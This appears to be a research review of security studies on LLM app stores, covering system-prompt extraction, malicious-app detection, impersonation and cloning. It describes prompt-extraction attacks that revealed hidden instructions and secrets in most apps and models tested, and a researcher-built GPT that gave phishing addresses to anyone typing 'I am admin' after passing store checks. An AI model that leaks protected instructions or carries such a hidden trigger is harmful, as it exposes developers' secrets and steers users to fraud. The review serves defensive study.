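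They think these attacks succeed because the model's attention, the weight it gives each earlier word as it writes, shifts from the defensive instruction to the user's request. Of the attention going to these two texts, the defensive instruction received a smaller share in successful attacks, starting from the first word of the answer. Their defense trains a short vector to pull attention back to the instruction. In their tests, it matched the best protection and improved usefulness by over 33 percent. Only a platform can use it, because a developer who types text into a form has no access to the model's numerical input.

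### How much harm a leak does

The teams disagree about how much it matters that hidden instructions can be extracted. Yu and colleagues concede that leaked instructions may sound harmless, but they treat extraction as a violation of the designer's work and privacy. Serpa and colleagues quote OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, which tells developers to assume that users can read a system prompt and not to rely on it for protection. On that view, the fault lies with the developer who hid something in the prompt.

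Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked texts. Every text revealed how the app worked, which is enough for someone to copy it. Far fewer contained anything else: 5.1 percent exposed workflow details such as tool calls, 4.7 percent held content from the app's private documents, and 2.9 percent gave the developer's personal details. Only 1.6 percent, from about 17 of the 1,200 apps tested, contained access secrets such as the keys that let a program use a paid service. One of these apps was a popular travel planner whose instructions included the developer's key for the Chinese map service Amap, which anyone who read it could have used at the developer's expense.

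The 80 to 99 percent rates measure how easily apps can be copied, while the share that exposes something dangerous is between one and two percent. Leaked tool details fall between the two in severity. Wu and colleagues extracted these details for all 40 custom tools they tried. The details can help an attacker find a weakly protected tool, though the weakness would exist without the leak.

All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated them, as medium severity, and paid some bounties. OpenAI's public policy is that model safety issues do not suit a bug bounty program because they are not individual bugs that it can fix directly.

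In NEVAN, Serpa and colleagues audited 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection. They gave each model a random 16-character string and an instruction never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to get the model to disclose the string, and software checked the replies for an exact match. By October 6, 2026, the agent had succeeded with 296 of the 346 models that could be tested, or 86 percent.

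Each success shows that the model once put a user's request above its developer's instruction, but not that it would reveal something it recognized as a customer's password. The 50 that resisted may yield to methods the agent did not try. The audit also covered bare models with a planted secret, so its rate is not comparable with the store rates, but it does show that the problem persists in models available in late 2026. The authors advise developers to keep secrets out of instructions and to enforce critical rules in ordinary software outside the model.

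### Whether researchers should extract the text

Extracting an app's instructions takes something its owner chose to keep private, and most owners have done nothing wrong. The BUPT and Southern California researchers say their work raises no ethical issue because they followed OpenAI's terms and used publicly accessible data. That is hard to accept, since the instructions of these public GPTs were not themselves public, and some developers had written explicit orders against disclosing them.

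The case for extracting hidden instructions is much stronger when the aim is to find harmful apps. The HUST researchers could not have compared GPTs' descriptions with their instructions without extracting the instructions, which malicious developers are the least likely to publish. Researchers can measure how easily models leak with less intrusive methods. Liang and colleagues used prompts that had already leaked, and Serpa and colleagues planted their own secret. But neither method could have shown how many real developers leave keys in their instructions, and Yang and colleagues could warn those developers only because they had read the instructions.

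The teams also handled the extracted instructions differently. Yu and colleagues deleted everything they had extracted. Yang and colleagues reported the leaks to platforms and developers and withheld each platform's leak rate. HUST keeps the instructions out of its public dataset, while *A First Look at GPT Apps* describes a plan to release them once a venue accepts the paper. Several of the papers print their extraction requests in full. Printing the requests probably adds little risk, since Yang and colleagues collected theirs from public websites, but releasing thousands of developers' private instructions would give copiers the material directly.

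## Judging from its text whether an app is malicious

Hou and colleagues at HUST recovered the instructions of 57,317 apps. They identified malicious apps mostly with software and checked samples of its decisions by hand. They classed 15,996 apps, or 27.91 percent, as having malicious intent. This figure depends heavily on which stores the apps came from and on what the group counted as malicious.

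### Three layers of concern

Hou and colleagues sort the problems into three layers. They counted 16,376 apps with "abusive potential", which could mislead or exploit people but give no clear evidence that the developer meant them to. This layer covers descriptions that don't match the instructions, outside services that collect more data than the privacy policy states, and developers with suspicious web domains. The group defines apps with "malicious intent" as those designed to harm, and identified them by harmful content in their instructions. The last layer, "backdoors", contains 616 apps that carried out harmful requests in live tests.

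"Backdoor" is a misleading name for that last layer, because it normally means a hidden way into a system that someone planted on purpose. The 616 apps got the label because they complied with ordinary requests for things like malware or phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). Compliance shows that a criminal could use the app, and the likely victims are outsiders, not the person chatting with it. In their July 2024 preprint, Hou and colleagues called this layer, which also had 616 apps, "exploitable vulnerabilities", a term that implies less about the developer's purpose.

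The group describes the apps with backdoors, its most serious layer, as a subset of the 15,996 it had already found malicious. But it drew the candidates for live testing from a wider pool of 31,494 apps that had only looked suspicious, so an app could be in that layer without being among the 15,996.

### Comparing the description with the instructions

The group used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta that is small by current standards, to compare each app's public description with its instructions. They gave the model both texts and asked for a score from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfectly aligned), with a reason. The prompt included examples for each 0.1 step of the scale. If the model returned no usable score, the program retried up to three times before passing the app to a person.

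This check needs both texts, which 44,549 apps had: 24,796 from FlowGPT, 12,234 from the GPT Store, 5,862 from Poe and 1,657 from Character.AI. Of these, 15,414 (34.6 percent) scored below 0.6, the group's cut-off. Roughly seven in ten of the low scorers got 0.25 or less, so a somewhat lower cut-off would have caught most of the same apps.

Some of the mismatches look like deliberate deception. A FlowGPT app named "New AI" had a friendly, garbled description, but its instructions required it to accept dangerous requests, including writing ransomware. Another called itself the most secure AI source but had complete virus code in its instructions. Malicious intent was the model's reason for relatively few of the low scores, though. Far more often, details differed or information was missing. An app called "Book Summary" promised to summarize books, but its instructions contained only the word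 "hello". Hou and colleagues attribute cases like this to oversight, inexperience or experimenting.

They report a false positive rate of about 7 percent for the tool but don't say how many apps they checked to get it. Even a perfectly accurate score would only measure how closely two texts match. A lazy developer and a dishonest one can get the same score, which is presumably why the group files mismatches under abusive potential.

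### Two detectors for harmful text

To find malicious intent, the group ran two detectors over the instructions.

The first, again Llama 3 8B, read each app's instructions and scored them from 0 to 1 in 14 categories: hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, profanity, extremism, spam, minors, regulated goods and services, personal decisions, personal information, links, gambling and politics. The program added up the 14 scores and flagged any app whose total reached 0.6. An app could reach that total by scoring 0.6 in a single category or 0.1 in each of six. Of the 23,505 apps it flagged, 8,310 had totals of 1 or less.

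The group calls this detector "self-refining". When the model failed to return a valid answer for an app, the app went into a set of hard cases. People labeled ten random cases from the set, gave them to the model as guidance, and had it try the rest again. This procedure doesn't correct confident wrong answers, because those apps never enter the set.

The second detector was ToxicDict, HUST's word list, with 31,783 entries in the same 14 categories. The group took words from the stores' policies and from public lists of offensive terms, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o suggest more. GPT-4o also translated the English and Chinese entries, so the list covers English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, German and French. A program searched each app's description and instructions for these words and flagged the app if it found at least two. To cut false alarms, the group dropped some words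 that turned up often but always alone.

The word list flagged 23,985 apps, 8,539 of them for matching exactly two words, which can be very weak evidence. The 15 most common matches included "love" (in 3,680 apps), "power" (2,668), "fight" (5,039) and "intimate" (7,257), which appear in many harmless stories. They also included "violent", "offensive" and "vulgar", words a careful developer would use to forbid such content. The language model can, at least in principle, distinguish "be vulgar" from "never be vulgar", which a word search can't do. Hou and colleagues give "Don't output violent content" as an example of what the model filters out.

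Both detectors flagged 15,996 apps, and at least one flagged 31,494. The group took the overlap as its result because an app had to look bad both in context and by its vocabulary, which removes many of the mistakes that either detector makes alone. It used the union to choose which apps to test live, where a false alarm only adds some work. The overlap was the right choice for a headline figure. With the union, the rate would have been 55 percent.

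The group also takes the similar results of the two methods as a sign that its approach is robust. The totals are close, but both detectors flagged only about half of the apps that at least one of them flagged.

The group checked 374 randomly sampled apps by hand and found the detection correct for 92.51 percent of them, with a stated margin of error of 5 percentage points. The sample seems to come from the 15,996 flagged apps, though the wording is ambiguous. If so, the figure is a precision, and it implies that roughly 1,200 apps were flagged wrongly. It doesn't measure how many harmful apps the overlap missed.

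For the separate detectors the group gives two error rates each:

| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 12.43% | 2.37% |
| Word list | 14.29% | 2.89% |

These rates are inconsistent with the counts under the usual definitions, in which a false positive rate is the share of harmless apps that a detector wrongly flags and a false negative rate is the share of harmful apps that it misses. With those definitions, the totals for both detectors imply about 19,000 harmful apps. Each detector would have caught more than 97 percent of them, so both would have flagged at least 18,000 of the same apps, but the overlap is only 15,996. The rates are consistent with the counts if they are shares of all the apps checked. The language model would then have been right about 85 percent of the time and the word list about 83 percent, and combining them would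 have improved the results.

The paper's reviewers also noted that a developer could evade the detectors with misspellings or special characters. Hou and colleagues reply that such evasion was not widespread in their data, but this is only mildly reassuring, because they looked for it with tools it is designed to defeat.

### Where the 28 percent comes from

The 27.91 percent is an average over stores that have little in common.

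| Store | Apps with readable instructions | Flagged by both detectors | Share flagged | Description scored below 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowGPT | 24,983 | 13,562 | 54.28% | 33.59% |
| GPT Store | 22,961 | 733 | 3.19% | 30.40% |
| Poe | 6,063 | 1,232 | 20.32% | 52.85% |
| Character.AI | 1,819 | 469 | 25.78% | 16.17% |
| Coze | 1,491 | 0 | 0% | not checked |
| Cici | 0 | not checked | not checked | not checked |
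| All six | 57,317 | 15,996 | 27.91% | 34.60% |

FlowGPT supplied 85 percent of the flagged apps. Of the 32,334 apps on the other stores, 2,434 were flagged, or about 7.5 percent. On the GPT Store, by far the largest of the six, the rate was 3.19 percent.

One way to correct for FlowGPT's large share of the readable instructions is to weight each store's rate by the number of apps HUST collected there. That gives about 6 percent for the five stores with any readable instructions. This estimate depends on the apps with readable instructions resembling those without, which is doubtful for every store.

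The 15,996 detected apps are about 2 percent of all 786,036 collected. This is a lower bound, because it assumes that every app whose instructions nobody read is harmless. The same detections give a rate between 2 and 28 percent, depending on the denominator. Any citation of the 28 percent should say that it covers only apps whose instructions HUST could read, nearly half of them from FlowGPT.

The zero for Coze is weak evidence about the store as a whole, because it covers only the fewer than 3 percent of apps whose developers had published their instructions. Hou and colleagues add that Coze helps developers generate instructions automatically, which they think makes apps safer. Automatic generation would also give the published texts a uniform, inoffensive style. Their results table adds to the problem by showing 0.00 percent for Coze and Cici in every column, though most of those tests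 were never run. The consistency check included no apps from either store, and Cici had no readable instructions at all.

The store figures also help to show whether a misleading description is a warning sign. The GPT Store and FlowGPT had nearly the same share of mismatched descriptions, 30 and 34 percent, although FlowGPT's share of flagged apps was 17 times as high. This suggests that carelessness is the main cause of mismatches. However, the group also found harmful content in 56.97 percent of the mismatched apps. It does not say whether it counted only apps that both detectors flagged or all apps that at least one flagged. If both had to flag an app, one would expect about 35 percent from the mix of stores alone, so a mismatch would be a useful clue. If one was enough, the figure is close to the 55 percent for all apps, and a mismatch would be almost no help in spotting harmful apps.

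### Whether harmful wording shows harmful intent

Both detectors look for objectionable content, but they feed a layer called malicious intent, which the group defines as apps designed to harm. Most of what the detectors found was sexual, violent or profane text, and a developer can write a lewd or bloodthirsty character without intending to harm the people who choose to talk to it.

The FlowGPT data support this objection. The site allows adult content if the developer marks the app "nsfw" (not safe for work), and 16,845 of the 34,345 FlowGPT apps in HUST's data had that mark. Instructions were public for 11,462 of them, and the detectors flagged 77.86 percent of those, or about 8,900 apps. These made up more than half of all the apps that HUST classed as malicious. Without the apps marked nsfw, the overall rate falls from 28 to about 15 percent.

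Hou and colleagues instead take this high rate among labeled apps with public instructions as a sign that there are many more malicious apps among those with private instructions. The private ones probably do contain a lot of sexual content too, but their labels tell users what they will get, so the content is hardly concealed.

There is also good evidence that many people want this material. Between April and August 2025, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study from New York University and Georgetown University, collected the texts that define 5.76 million Character.AI chatbots. It analyzed 1,468 of the most popular ones and a random sample of 1,000, all in English. Of the popular chatbots, 63 percent set up an intimate relationship with the user, from spouse to secret crush, and 22 percent had violent themes, compared with 51 and 12 percent in the random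 sample. About 8 percent of the popular characters belonged to the mafia or another criminal gang. The study compares the typical plot to romantic fiction and found that the violent language was mostly not very graphic.

In 2,078 Reddit posts from the same study, some users complained that chatbots pushed sexual or violent scenes on them, and others complained that the site's filters blocked even a kiss. A detector that counts "intimate", "love" and "violence" as toxic words will flag much of such a site, whatever its developers intended.

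The objection has limits, though, because role-play can do harm that nobody planned. Some of the relationships that Kieserman and colleagues read were between an adult and a minor, and the site admitted teenagers at the time. They reported one chatbot described as a pedophile, and it was still on the site several months later. Such content is a serious matter for a store's moderators, and HUST's categories for minors, self-harm and extremism are aimed at it. Some of the flagged apps are also plainly malicious, as the instructions of "New AI" show. But the figure of 15,996 includes both these apps and thousands of ordinary erotic characters, and a reader can't separate them.

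A narrower definition leads to much smaller numbers. Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, a study from Indiana University with data from 2023, counted an app as malicious only if it could help with cybercrime by writing malicious code, phishing emails or scam web pages. They worked in three steps:

1. They searched Poe and FlowGPT with 73 keywords taken from advertisements for criminal AI services, which returned 749 apps.
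2. They ran a text classifier over the titles, descriptions, welcome messages and visible instructions, which left 571 suspicious apps.
3. They sent those apps malicious requests, three times each, and kept the ones that gave at least one usable answer, such as code that compiled.

Only 198 apps passed, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Of the apps that a search for criminal terms found and a classifier then flagged, only about one in three could do what the researchers were looking for. Few apps passed HUST's own live tests, too. The 616 that did would make up less than 4 percent of the 15,996 even if they all belonged to that group. However, the tests covered only apps that matched certain keywords, so they may have missed others.

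A few malicious apps can still reach many users. The malicious FlowGPT apps that Lin and colleagues found averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary apps they picked for comparison. In the HUST data, more than half of the 469 flagged Character.AI apps had over 5,000 interactions, and one had nearly 32 million.

Some counts for the GPT Store use yet another standard: whether an app breaks the store's rules. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier HUST study, reviewed 1,000 GPTs and cited one called "Anti-Communist GPT" as an example of a violation because it dealt with politics. Its users presumably knew what they were getting. Because an app can break a rule without harming anyone, or harm people without breaking a rule, the rate of violations is not the rate of malicious apps either.

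### A much lower count of the GPT Store

The largest study of rule-breaking on the GPT Store comes from Germany. *GPTRACKER* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the software company Flexera, collected 755,297 GPTs between March and October 2024. Every two weeks, its crawler searched the official store for each of the 10,000 most common English words. Unlike the Chinese studies of the store, it therefore doesn't rely on GPTZoo or any other directory, but searching in English will miss many GPTs in other languages.

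They found 2,051 GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules, which is 0.27 percent. HUST's overall rate is about a hundred times higher.

The German team judged each GPT only by its public name, description and conversation starters, which are sample questions the developer provides. A small version of GPT-4o rated each GPT's risk from 0 to 1 for 11 kinds of forbidden use, three times each, and the team averaged the ratings. To choose a cut-off, two researchers labeled 459 GPTs by hand. A cut-off of 0.7 worked best, with 74 percent precision, and left 3,166 GPTs. Two researchers then reviewed them all and kept only those that both considered violations.

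That last step removed about a third of the flagged GPTs. The team examined 120 of these false alarms and found that 63 GPTs showed no apparent misuse, 26 were built to prevent misuse (by detecting scams, for example), 22 were games or fictional characters, and 9 gave too little information. Fiction and protective tools, which made up two in five of the sample, must also cause false alarms in HUST's detectors. The problem should be worse on FlowGPT and Character.AI, where much of the content is fiction.

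The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other. Of 120 disputes the team examined, 40 were over GPTs with a harmless purpose that could be misused, 38 were over GPTs that had alarming names such as "Poison Maker" but were not otherwise alarming, and 37 were over GPTs named after real or fictional criminals. The team left all of them out of the final count, which Shen and colleagues call a conservative lower bound. They add that ideas of what is inappropriate differ between cultures.

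**Explaining the gap.** Most of the hundredfold difference disappears once the comparison covers the same store. HUST's rate for the GPT Store was 3.19 percent, about 12 times the German one. Several differences could account for the rest, and they all push in the same direction:

- HUST read the hidden instructions, where a developer can put things that the listing doesn't mention. The German team could not see these.
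- HUST's rate covers only the 22,961 GPTs whose instructions it had. Divided by all 663,119 GPTs in its data, its 733 flagged apps make 0.11 percent, which is less than the German figure.
- The German team had two people confirm each case, while HUST checked a sample.
- HUST counted toxic wording in 14 categories. The German team asked whether a GPT was offering a forbidden service, and left out medical, legal and financial advice because OpenAI's rules on them had become unclear.

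Nobody has run both methods on the same GPTs, so how much each difference contributes is unknown. The German figure could also be much too low. Shen and colleagues found no violations in a check of 120 GPTs that their system had passed, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 2.5 percent, which would mean nearly 19,000 more GPTs. A search for "jailbreak" among the GPTs below the cut-off turned up four violations, three of them with a score of 0.69.

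The two studies also found different kinds of problems. Sexual content, violence and profanity were the most common in HUST's data. The German team counted 710 GPTs under illegal activity, 544 under fraud and 338 under economic harm, which includes gambling, but only 174 under pornography. Many of the fraud GPTs help users pass off AI-written text as their own, including the most used violating GPT of all, which had 300,000 interactions. A student who uses such a tool is not really its victim. As with HUST's malicious apps, only some of the German team's "misused" GPTs are meant to harm their own users.

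Other information in the listing doesn't help much to identify the violators, because they differ far too little from ordinary GPTs to judge any single app by it. About 22 percent of violators had knowledge files, compared with 24 percent of ordinary GPTs. Violators were somewhat more likely to connect to an outside service (4.4 versus 2.6 percent) and to be in the "Other" category or none at all (49 versus 42 percent).

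### Developers' domains and uploaded files

If an app's text can make a malicious app look harmless or a harmless one look malicious, evidence from outside the text is useful. HUST researchers tried two such sources and found one disappointing, though they may have judged it too quickly.

Some developers use a web domain as their public name. Hou and colleagues extracted 7,623 valid domains from 309,049 author names, nearly all from the GPT Store, and looked them up in two services. Google Safe Browsing, Google's list of dangerous sites, flagged none of them. On VirusTotal, at least one security company marked 677 as malicious or suspicious. The owners of those domains had published 4,264 apps, and the group found malicious intent in 106 (2.49 percent), none of them from the three worst-rated domains. The group concludes that a developer's domain is an unreliable guide to whether an app is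 malicious.

The right comparison for the 2.49 percent depends on how many of the 4,264 apps HUST had instructions for. If it had them for all 4,264, the rate is slightly below the 3.19 percent for GPT Store apps with known instructions, and a suspicious domain is no evidence that an app is malicious. But HUST had instructions for only 3.5 percent of its GPT Store apps. If the proportion was similar among the 4,264, the proper comparison is with the 0.11 percent of all GPT Store apps that the detectors flagged. Apps from suspicious domains would then be more than 20 times as likely to be flagged as the average app.

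A deeper problem is that the test checks the domains against the text, although the main reason to look at domains is to catch apps whose text is harmless. A phishing operation wants a GPT that looks respectable, so one would expect to find nothing wrong with its instructions.

Shen and colleagues checked the domains that appeared on GPTs. Because a single complaint on VirusTotal may be a mistake, they called a domain malicious only if at least four security companies did. They also followed redirects. Of 26,275 domains, 50 (0.2 percent) were malicious by this standard, compared with the 9 percent that HUST marked based on one verdict. The 50 domains appeared on 446 GPTs. Security companies on VirusTotal linked 33 of the domains to phishing and 28 to malware, including some to both.

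Most of these GPTs posed as legitimate services. One developer made 21 GPTs about subjects like quantum computing and cryptocurrency, each pointing users to a trading site. VirusTotal rated the address harmless, but it forwarded visitors to a phishing page. Another developer had 80 GPTs on unrelated topics, and the developer's name linked to a site that VirusTotal associated with malware. People had used GPTs connected to that site 139,435 times. A detector that searches instructions for toxic words would be unlikely to flag any of these GPTs, though they are closer to the everyday meaning of "malicious" than most of the 15,996. A malicious domain is also stronger evidence against the developer than a toxic word, because OpenAI requires developers to prove that they control a domain before it displays it.

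HUST also examined the GPTs' knowledge files. It identified 192,714 of them, but OpenAI's restrictions allowed it to download only CSV files, and it got 559, or 0.3 percent of the total. The group searched these for ToxicDict words, ran them through VirusTotal, and reports malicious content in 198 of the 559, or 35.42 percent.

The result gives little support to Hou and colleagues' claim that it highlights the potential for knowledge files to carry malware. A CSV file is a table of text and does nothing by itself. The group does not report how many of the 198 came from VirusTotal and how many from the word search. The word search is the likelier source, since a long table could easily contain two words from a list of more than 31,000. It would also flag a collection of abusive comments uploaded to help a GPT recognize abuse.

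The group demonstrated the danger more convincingly by building an example. It published a GPT called "TaskMaster", described as a task manager, with a list of phishing addresses among its knowledge files. The app looked like a task manager to ordinary users but gave an address from the list to anyone who typed "I am admin". It passed OpenAI's checks, and the researchers deleted it after the experiment. A similar app on FlowGPT also worked. The experiment shows that a knowledge file can hide criminal material behind an innocent description, but not that any developer has used one that way.

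## Finding impersonators and copies

An app with harmless text can still mislead people by impersonating another app. In *LLM App Squatting and Cloning*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2024), all at HUST, built LLMappCrazy to find two kinds of imitation. Squatting misleads users by giving an app the same or nearly the same name as a popular one, such as "Canva Pro" for an app unrelated to the design company Canva. Cloning means reproducing what another app does, which for an LLM app mostly means copying its text. It can take another developer's audience even if it misleads nobody.

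### Generating look-alike names

LLMappCrazy looks for impersonators by altering a popular app's name in 14 ways and searching GPTZoo for GPTs with the resulting names. It extends AppCrazy, which Hu and colleagues wrote for phone apps. Xie and colleagues ran LLMappCrazy on the 1,000 top-ranked GPTs in GPTs App, the directory behind GPTZoo. The examples below use DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator.

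| Alteration | Example | GPTs found |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrange the parts | E·DALL | 3,294 |
| Add a word | DALL·E pro | 1,150 |
| Remove punctuation | DALLE | 584 |
| Change upper or lower case | dall·e | 458 |
| Replace a vowel | DELL·E | 98 |
| Drop a vowel | DLL·E | 93 |
| Add a symbol | DALL·E+ | 56 |
| Shorten a double letter | DAL·E | 30 |
| Add characters | DALL·E1 | 28 |
| Replace punctuation | DALL-E | 26 |
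| Use a common misspelling | DA11·E | 7 |
| Add a vowel | DAALL·E | 5 |
| Add an emoji | DALL·E plus an emoji | 5 |
| Lengthen a double letter | DALLL·E | 0 |

The column totals 5,834, of which only 233 are spelling changes, the classic squatting method. An impostor on the GPT Store has little reason to misspell a name because the store lets any number of GPTs share one. Xie and colleagues found 6,094 GPTs with exactly the same name as one in the top 1,000.

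More than half of the altered names came from rearranging words, which is weak evidence of imitation. Two developers could easily arrive at "Logo Maker AI" and "AI Logo Maker" separately, since both are natural names for the same kind of product.

A pilot run on ten heavily used GPTs raises the same doubt. AppCrazy generated 625 names for them, which led to 28 squatters that the researchers confirmed by hand. They also came across 34 squatters that it had missed. LLMappCrazy generated 14,520 names and found 206 GPTs, but 175 of those matched variants of "Python", "Image Generator" or "Logo Creator", which are ordinary words for a subject or a task. It found two for "Canva" and none for "Consensus", a research assistant with over 5 million chats. Xie and colleagues describe a manual check only for AppCrazy's matches, so the two totals can't be compared fairly.

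### Comparing the text of two apps

To find clones, the researchers first looked for apps with identical descriptions or instructions, then used two measures to find nearly identical instructions.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. LLMappCrazy converts it to a similarity score:

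similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

Turning one invented name, "Tutor Finch", into another, "Tuter Finch Pro", takes one substitution (o to e) and four insertions (a space, P, r and o), so the edit distance is 5. The longer name has 15 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 5/15, or 0.67. Without the "Pro", "Tuter Finch" is one edit away and scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91.

Both scores are below the tool's cut-off of 0.95, although both names are obvious imitations. Edit distance is too strict for short names, and LLMappCrazy applies it only to instructions. A 1,000-character text can differ by almost 50 characters and still count as a near-copy.

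A copier who rewords the text will defeat edit distance. The other measure uses BERT, a language model that turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **v₁** and **v₂**:

similarity = (**v₁** · **v₂**) / (‖**v₁**‖ ‖**v₂**‖)

The cut-off is again 0.95. Both measures skip instructions under 50 characters. The BERT measure also skips those over 512 bytes, about a short paragraph, so it covered only 12,048 apps, compared with 42,544 for edit distance. Neither measure would detect a long set of instructions that a developer had copied and reworded.

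HUST found 1,637 near-copies in 557 groups using edit distance, and 2,113 in 253 groups using BERT. FlowGPT, where most developers publish their instructions, accounted for 83 percent of these detections. With exact matching, HUST found 1,058 apps with identical instructions and 8,765 with identical descriptions; 209 apps had both. Most of the identical descriptions (7,570) were on the GPT Store, where HUST could seldom read the instructions.

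These totals include the originals. If every group contains one original, the 557 groups found by edit distance hold at most 1,080 copies. The most heavily used "clone", with 27.5 million conversations, may be the app that others copied.

### Two versions of the results

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025) presented a revised paper at a software-engineering conference in June 2025, and its main figures differ from those in the November 2024 preprint.

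| Stage | Stores | Preprint, 2024 | Published, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same name as a top-1,000 app | GPT Store | 6,094 | 6,094 |
| Altered version of such a name | GPT Store | 5,834 | 5,187 |
| Altered names, after dropping common names | GPT Store | 2,871 | 2,871 |
| "Squatting apps" from which the sample came | six in 2024, GPT Store in 2025 | 3,509 | 5,187 |
| "Cloning apps" from which the sample came | six | 9,575 | 13,325 |
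| Malicious share of sampled squatting apps | as above | 65 of 347 (18.7%) | 17 of 358 (4.7%) |
| Malicious share of sampled cloning apps | as above | 18 of 370 (4.9%) | 68 of 370 (18.4%) |

The gap between 5,834 and 5,187 probably comes from GPTs that matched under more than one alteration. Both papers give both numbers in different places. The preprint's introduction counts 6,094 GPTs with identical names, while its results section gives 7,119. The introduction calls these GPTs "name cloning apps", but a shared name does not show that one GPT copied another's function.

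The preprint does not explain how the researchers arrived at 3,509 squatting apps across six stores. They had rankings of popular apps only for the GPT Store, so they could not have searched the other five in the same way. The 3,509 apps appear to be the near-copies found by edit distance and BERT, which together made 3,750 detections. Removing duplicates could well leave 3,509.

The published paper supports this reading. Its total of 13,325 clones is the sum of 9,575, 1,637 and 2,113. The preprint lists one app with 12,969,368 conversations as a squatting app, while the published version lists it as a cloning app. The preprint's "squatting apps" were therefore probably clones, and its 18.7 percent should not be cited as the malicious share of apps with imitative names.

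### How many were malicious

The researchers inspected random samples by hand. They chose the sample sizes with a standard formula for a 95 percent confidence level and a margin of error of 5 percentage points, where *N* is the number of apps in the group:

n = 384 / (1 + 383/N)

The sample-size formula gives 347 for 3,509 apps, 358 for 5,187 and 370 for 9,575. The clone sample in both papers is 370, but the published paper has 13,325 clones, for which the formula gives 374.

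The results also suggest that the researchers did not draw a new clone sample. Of the 65 malicious "squatting" apps in the preprint, 7 encouraged users to break the rules, 1 linked to an unknown website and 57 promoted inappropriate content. The percentages in the published paper imply the same three counts among the clones, plus 3 fraudulent apps, the same number of fraudulent clones as in the preprint. A new sample would be very unlikely to reproduce these counts.

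If the researchers did carry over the old judgments, 18.4 percent is too high for clones as a whole. Weighting the preprint's two rates by group size gives about 8.6 percent. The two rates probably differ because the near-copies came mostly from FlowGPT, which has a lot of adult content, and the exact copies mostly from the GPT Store.

An app in these samples counts as "malicious" if it broke usage policies. Most of the offending clones promoted sexual, violent or illegal material, which can break a policy without deceiving anyone. Among the 17 offending squatters in the published paper, 6 risked recording users' private data and 11 were suspected of misleading users. The abstract also mentions malware and aggressive advertising, but neither appears in the breakdown. Xie and colleagues do not say how many people judged each app or how often they agreed.

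Neither paper includes a comparison sample of ordinary apps. The 4.7 percent rate for squatters has an uncertainty range of about 3 to 7.5 percent, and HUST's text detectors flagged 3.2 percent of the GPT Store apps whose instructions the group could read. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that GPTs with imitative names are more dangerous than others.

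### Why honest apps look alike

The most duplicated name in the top 1,000 was "Prompt Engineer", which 214 other GPTs shared, followed by "Translator", "Research Assistant", "Resume Builder" and "Logo Creator". Xie and colleagues suggest that the copies of "Prompt Engineer" may be exploiting its popularity. But the name is also a job title and an obvious choice for a GPT that writes prompts.

The researchers excluded look-alikes by the same developer. To account for generic names, they also ran a separate count without common names, which cut the top 1,000 to 654 names and the squatters from 5,187 to 2,871. Higher-ranked apps had more look-alikes, which the researchers attribute to visibility and demand. Another possible reason is that popular apps do common jobs and have common names.

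Matching text is better evidence of copying than a matching name, but it can also occur when no developer has copied another. Xie and colleagues describe no minimum length for identical descriptions, so two developers who each wrote "Helps you write essays" would count as a match. They also don't mention removing pairs by the same developer from the clone counts, and a developer who publishes thousands of apps from one template will produce many such pairs. Their example of near-copying is three apps whose instructions are slightly different wordings of a clumsy question about selling expensive shirts. These look like one person's repeated attempts at a question, although the paper does not identify the developers.

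Two other studies suggest that similar text is common and exact copying between builders is rarer. Zhang and colleagues at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the University of Southern California found more than 705 apps with nearly identical names and descriptions among the 10,000 most popular GPTs. Wei, Xue and two co-authors compared the instructions they extracted from 10,000 GPTs and found 119 pairs with a similarity above 0.95. Only two pairs had identical instructions and different builders.

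The HUST study's most convincing evidence is the 227 apps that closely resembled others in name, description and instructions at once, a much smaller number than its headline totals. Two apps can share a name by chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a close match on all three. Some of the 227 may still be originals or one developer's listings on several stores. The researchers could recognize such listings only when the author names were identical.

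### Copies among tool servers and skills

Many developers publish MCP servers on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, and name them by adding "mcp" to the name of the product the server connects to. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025, University of Delaware) describes how an attacker could exploit this by publishing "package-mcp-server" beside a genuine "package-mcp". In data from June and July 2025, Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in such additions, and 80.6 percent of the groups had different maintainers. These figures measure the opportunity for confusion, but two developers who independently write a connector for the same product would also form such a group, and Li and Gao report no check of how many packages were impostors.

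Researchers can read the code of many MCP servers, which makes copying easier to confirm. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) compared 7,508 MCP repositories, excluding pairs by the same developer. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct code tokens (words and symbols) that two repositories share divided by the number that appear in either. The other was ssdeep, which looks for matching stretches of code. For each measure, the team inspected 20 pairs from each range of scores, ignoring shared boilerplate. In the highest range, they confirmed 12 of the 20 pairs as clones for Jaccard similarity and 17 of the 20 for ssdeep.

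The lower Jaccard ranges contribute more to the total number of clones. The top range had only 758 pairs, compared with 107,481 in the middle range. Of 20 pairs sampled from the middle range, 5 were clones. Even if the true clone rate there were about 11 percent, the low end of the margin of error, the middle range would hold more than ten times as many clones as the top range has pairs. A strict cut-off like HUST's 0.95 reduces false accusations but may miss most of the copying.

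*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that near-duplicates made up 2.8 percent of the tool texts in its sample, but none remained after the comparison excluded tools from the same server. This does not necessarily contradict the previous result, because the study compared wording, and two servers can share code while describing their tools differently.

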